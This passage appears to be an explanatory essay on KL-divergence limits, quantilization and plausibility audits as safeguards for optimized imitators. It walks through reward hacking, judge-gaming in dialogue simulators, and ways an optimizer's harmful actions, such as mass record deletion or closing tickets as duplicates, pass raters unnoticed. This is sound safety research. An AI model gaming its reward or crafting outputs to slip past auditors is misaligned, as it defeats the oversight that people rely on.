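3. The twin needs some extra code to recognize the event and pursue the score. If this takes Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original program's weight.
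4. Until the event, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights.
5. When the event happens, at least a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight predicts a switch to pursuing the score. An optimizer that makes this switch diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over all its later decisions together.

The result holds even if the demonstrators would never behave this way, because the imitator has no record of what they do after the event. Before the event, the optimizer can copy the imitator and use none of its budget. More training data helps only by using up simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues proved that these run out extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

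A total limit of 10 nats allows about 14 bits of extra code, less than two typed characters. A program that pursues a score would surely need more, so the theorem does not show that this limit is dangerous. But the optimizer uses nats to switch to such a program only once, while a limit set per decision adds up. Over a million decisions, even a limit of 0.01 nats per decision allows 10,000 nats in total, enough for about 1,800 characters of code. The theorem also can't establish how a real language model would behave, because no computer can run the ideal imitator in full.

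Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, even with a perfect imitator. An optimizer allowed a total variation distance of 0.05 from real clerks can move 5 percentage points of probability from low-scoring actions to others. If it gave any of this to the second-best action, it could improve its score by moving that share to the best action, without increasing the distance. Cohen and colleagues use this argument to prove that only the highest-scoring actions gain probability. If deletion scores highest, the optimizer will delete records on about 5 percent of tickets, which is 5 million times the clerks' rate. A KL limit restricts an action more tightly the rarer it is, and rules it out completely if the base never takes it.

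### The silent teacher

To test part of this theory, Cohen and colleagues used a version of the language model Mixtral 8x7B that was trained only to predict text, so it imitated whoever wrote that text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, while the optimizer wrote the teacher's by adjusting Mixtral's word probabilities. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive DistilBERT, a small text classifier, rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the teacher learned to maximize its total reward.

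Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for each token's divergence. Cohen and colleagues could not find a suitable penalty. A low one stopped restraining the teacher once it found a high-reward strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. They therefore built a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation into the network. Three training runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it earned much less reward than the others. This is reasonable in a study of strong optimizers, but the remaining six runs therefore don't show how often training produces the same behavior.

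The teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and because empty turns were so short, many more of them fit into the conversation. The 20-nat teachers used much of their budget early to establish a pattern of mutual silence. They also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more turns. The 10-nat teachers did not have enough budget to change the spacing or to ensure that the student stayed silent, and they were silent only part of the time.

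Staying silent used little of the budget because Mixtral bases its predictions on the text so far. The first empty turn is unlikely, but after several, another becomes likely. A log of deletions could have the same effect on the clerk imitator. The first deletion would use 9.2 nats of an optimizer's budget, but the tenth might use almost none, because the imitator would by then give deletions a high probability. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without increasing the budget, empty replies became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10.

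They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimized teacher. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Less optimized teacher | More optimized teacher | Less optimized judged "better" | Less optimized judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral alone | 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
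| Mixtral alone | 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats | 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

These comparisons confirm that optimization made the conversations worse and simpler. They do not test a plausibility audit, because the judge was a language model and was not asked whether a human teacher would act this way.

Cohen and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025, but replications are hard to find, and the models they used are now far behind the best. Related work suggests that a KL limit strict enough to prevent cheating can also prevent useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without such a limit exploited its grading program 49.8 percent of the time under one type of prompt. A heavier KL penalty suppressed this, but largely by preventing the model from learning, since accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original model's. *Modification-Considering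 Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that when the best behavior is very different from the safe reference, a related penalty strong enough to stop the cheating also stops the improvement.

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models had a KL limit of this kind. Some developers have since dropped it, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

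### One conversation in 22,000

Cohen and colleagues doubted that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." Although the 10-nat teacher's behavior was at most 10 nats from Mixtral's, they therefore inferred that it was probably more than 10 nats from that of the people who produced the data, which is the comparison a plausibility audit needs.

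The inference holds for a teacher that falls silent in every conversation. Its divergence from people is at least log(1/D), where D is the share of human conversations in which the teacher falls silent, so it exceeds 10 nats if D is below 1 in 22,026. But the 10-nat teachers were silent only part of the time. If they fell silent in half of their conversations, a D of 1 in 22,026 would guarantee a divergence of only about 4.3 nats, and D would have to be below about 1 in 2 billion for the silence alone to guarantee more than 10. Other differences in the teachers' behavior might account for the rest, but nobody has measured them.

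The 20-nat teachers fell silent much more consistently, so the inference applies better to them. But their budget was larger, so showing that they were further from people than from Mixtral would require a human rate below 1 in 485 million. A person can reasonably have an opinion about a rate of 1 in 22,000 conversations, but hardly about one that low.

The judgment is still believable, because most people have taken part in or overheard thousands of conversations and would remember a teacher who kept responding to a student with silence. In the experiments on causes of death, people tended to overestimate the frequency of very rare events. If Cohen and colleagues made the same error, the true rate would be even lower than they thought, which would strengthen their conclusion.

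But they did not count any conversations, and they knew which transcripts came from the optimizer. It is also unclear whose behavior they should have estimated. Mixtral imitates documents, and some documents contain blank turns for reasons unrelated to how teachers talk. A language worksheet, for example, may print "Teacher:" and "Student:" with empty lines for pupils to fill in. Mistral AI has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check how common such pages are.

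A program could make a rough check by searching a similar collection of text for repeated empty turns. If it found none in about 66,000 conversations, the rate would be below 1 in 22,000 with 95 percent confidence. The clerks' employer could run the same search on its own records, which would come from the people the imitator copies.

### Odd behavior and ordinary-looking harm

A judge would probably notice the silent teacher because the fault is visible in the transcript, even if the judge doesn't know how the optimizer earns its reward or what happens to the student afterwards. But the judge has to see enough of the conversation. A rater who saw one turn at a time and judged whether it was plausible given the previous turns might pass nearly all of them, because one empty turn could be a formatting mistake, and after ten empty turns an eleventh would be expected.

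A commenter on the LessWrong page for Cohen and colleagues' paper suspected that behavior of this kind would also look strange in a high-level summary, and proposed checking that an optimizer's output looks normal at every scale, from single tokens to the summary. Human raters could similarly review a summary of a clerk imitator's whole day as well as its individual actions, since an entry such as "Deleted the payment records on 100 tickets" is hard to overlook.

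The theory gives some reason to expect visible faults, because the departures from the imitator that incur the smallest penalty are those with a short description, and constant repetition is both simple and easy to see. But many simple rules produce ordinary-looking behavior. For example, "Mark every difficult ticket as a duplicate" is as simple as "say nothing", but its results look ordinary because clerks mark tickets as duplicates every day.

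A KL limit gives little protection in such a case. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, restates a standard result about the best strategy for an optimizer that pays a KL penalty. It takes each action with a probability proportional to

M(a) × exp(R(a)/β),

where R(a) is the written score and β is the strength of the penalty. If two actions have the same imitator probability, only the score decides between them. Suppose clerks mark 5 percent of tickets as duplicates and ask for a receipt on another 5 percent, and the imitator copies both rates exactly. If marking a duplicate scores 1, asking for a receipt scores 0 and β is 0.25, the optimizer will mark duplicates about 55 times as often as it asks for receipts. Many of those customers will have a real dispute that nobody looks into.

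Raters who saw the imitator's proposals would be right to pass them, because M(a)/D(a) is one. They would also pass most of the optimizer's individual choices, since a clerk might well mark any one of those tickets as a duplicate. The harm depends on whether the ticket really is a duplicate and on how many others the optimizer closes in the same way. Quantilization limits how much more often the optimizer can do this than the clerks, but a limit of 1,000 times their rate has no effect on an action they already take 5 percent of the time.

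Some well-known examples of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, are equally hard to recognize from a single action. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a hypothetical cleaning robot that closes its cameras because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. A person might close a camera for many good reasons, so a rater who doesn't know about the reward has no cause for suspicion. The paper also mentions social media systems that promote emotionally extreme posts to increase engagement. A friend could have made any one of these recommendations, and the harm comes from making millions of them.

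An auditor has to look at consequences to catch such harm. The paper describes a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalizes an optimizer when its combinations of situations and actions differ from a baseline, so the optimizer is also penalized for leading the system into unusual situations. An office could compare the share of customers who reopen a ticket within a month with the share under human clerks. Raters could help choose what to count, but asking them whether each action looks human would add little.

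### Training a system to win approval

A judge's approval also becomes weaker evidence if the system has learned to get it. Suppose raters pass 95 percent of sound proposals and 10 percent of deletions, depending on how the imitator words them. A sound proposal is then 9.5 times as likely to pass as a deletion. Now suppose the system writes 50 versions of each deletion and can predict which ones will pass. If each version independently has a 10 percent chance, at least one will pass 99.5 percent of the time. A pass is then no longer evidence that a proposal is sound, even though the raters are as careful as before.

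Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a language model directly for this kind of approval. The model was meant to imitate individual users of chatbots and Reddit. During training, a larger language model acted as the judge. It saw a user's earlier messages, the user's real next reply and the simulator's reply, and rated from 1 to 7 which reply seemed to come from the real user. The simulator's reward increased with its rating, but only up to 5. The researchers added this ceiling because early versions had learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real users' replies.

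They then recruited 360 people to judge ten pairs of replies each. For each pair, participants read the user's history and tried to pick the real reply. The table shows how often participants chose the simulator's reply. Each figure is based on 600 judgments.

| Simulator | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 49% | 41% |
| Trained for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
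| Trained to seem human | 57% | 50% |

Approval from a language model therefore carried over to people. The margins of error are about 5 or 6 points, so the 57 percent for chat is probably above chance. A figure above 50 percent suggests that participants noticed a real difference and took it for a sign of a human, as with GPT-4.5 in the imitation game.

The simulator learned more than how to please judges, since a different language model rated its replies about as similar in content to the real ones as those of the simulator trained for similarity. But all these tests used typical messages, not rare ones. Wang and colleagues warn that the simulator may learn to exploit any blind spots in their training judge.

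Other researchers have also seen a judge's scores rise while a model got worse at imitating people. *Echo-N1* (2025) used a language model judge to reward a chatbot for sounding human, and the reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange text that fooled the judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) rewarded a small model when a judge found its next line of dialogue similar to the real one and complete in its information. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the average log-probability that the model gave to the real human replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 for a version that reasoned before answering. Training the model to predict the real replies instead raised the figure to −1.72.

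Two human annotators compared the models' lines with the real ones on 100 samples per model. The models trained on the judge's scores won none of these comparisons, while the original model won 36.5 percent. The judge-trained models wrote long, overly polite replies and sometimes offered several possible lines in parentheses. Many of these tricks also worked less well on a stronger language model that was not used in the training.

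A judge who stays out of the training can therefore still catch faults that the training judge has come to miss. The two judges are only partly independent if they share mistaken beliefs, as the readers in Jakesch's experiments did about machine-written profiles. A company can also gradually lose the outside judge's independence by adjusting the clerk imitator after every audit until the raters stop objecting. It is then selecting for their approval, even though their verdicts never enter the written score.

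### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues recommend changing the imitator so that optimizers have fewer overestimated actions to exploit. They build on the cautious imitator from the 2022 paper, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading candidate models assigns, and uses the remaining probability for asking the demonstrator. Suppose three candidates describe the clerks as follows.

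| | Refund | Request a receipt | Refer to a manager | Ask a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Candidate B | 55% | 35% | 10% | – |
| Candidate C | 58% | 31% | 11% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

If the candidates' estimates for deletion were 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million, the imitator would use the lowest. As long as the true description of the clerks is among the leading candidates, the imitator can't overestimate the probability of any action. An optimizer then never diverges more from the clerks than from the imitator, so a divergence budget measured from the imitator also holds for the clerks. The same reasoning restores the quantilizer's cap. Since M(a) is at most D(a), Q(a) is at most D(a)/q.

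A setting called α controls how many candidates count as leading. The imitator ranks candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those above it. A smaller α keeps more candidates, which makes the imitator safer but causes more disagreement and more questions. If α is less than δ times the true candidate's initial weight, the chance of ever dropping the true candidate is at most δ. The designer has to guess that initial weight to set α this way.

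The proven limits on how often the imitator asks are very loose. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2022 that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, has a finite expected total. Questions therefore become rarer but may never stop. In their travel agent example, the limit on this total would be about 2 × 10^50 if all the candidates started with equal weight. The imitator asked only a few hundred times, so the method may do much better in practice than the theory guarantees. The limit on the probability of a bad event is also weak, because it falls only with the cube of a logarithm as the event becomes rarer among people.

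The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a modern language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing them may be progress toward one, but they hesitate to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behavior could limit how far a system surpasses people.

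Asking clerks for help makes better use of them than asking whether an action is plausible, because a clerk who receives a difficult ticket only has to handle it, not estimate how often colleagues would take some action. An auditor could borrow part of the idea by training several imitators on the same records and showing raters the proposals on which the imitators' probabilities differ most. Raters would then see a deletion if one imitator gave it a probability of 1 in 10,000 and another gave it 1 in 100 million, but not if all of them gave it 1 in 10,000.
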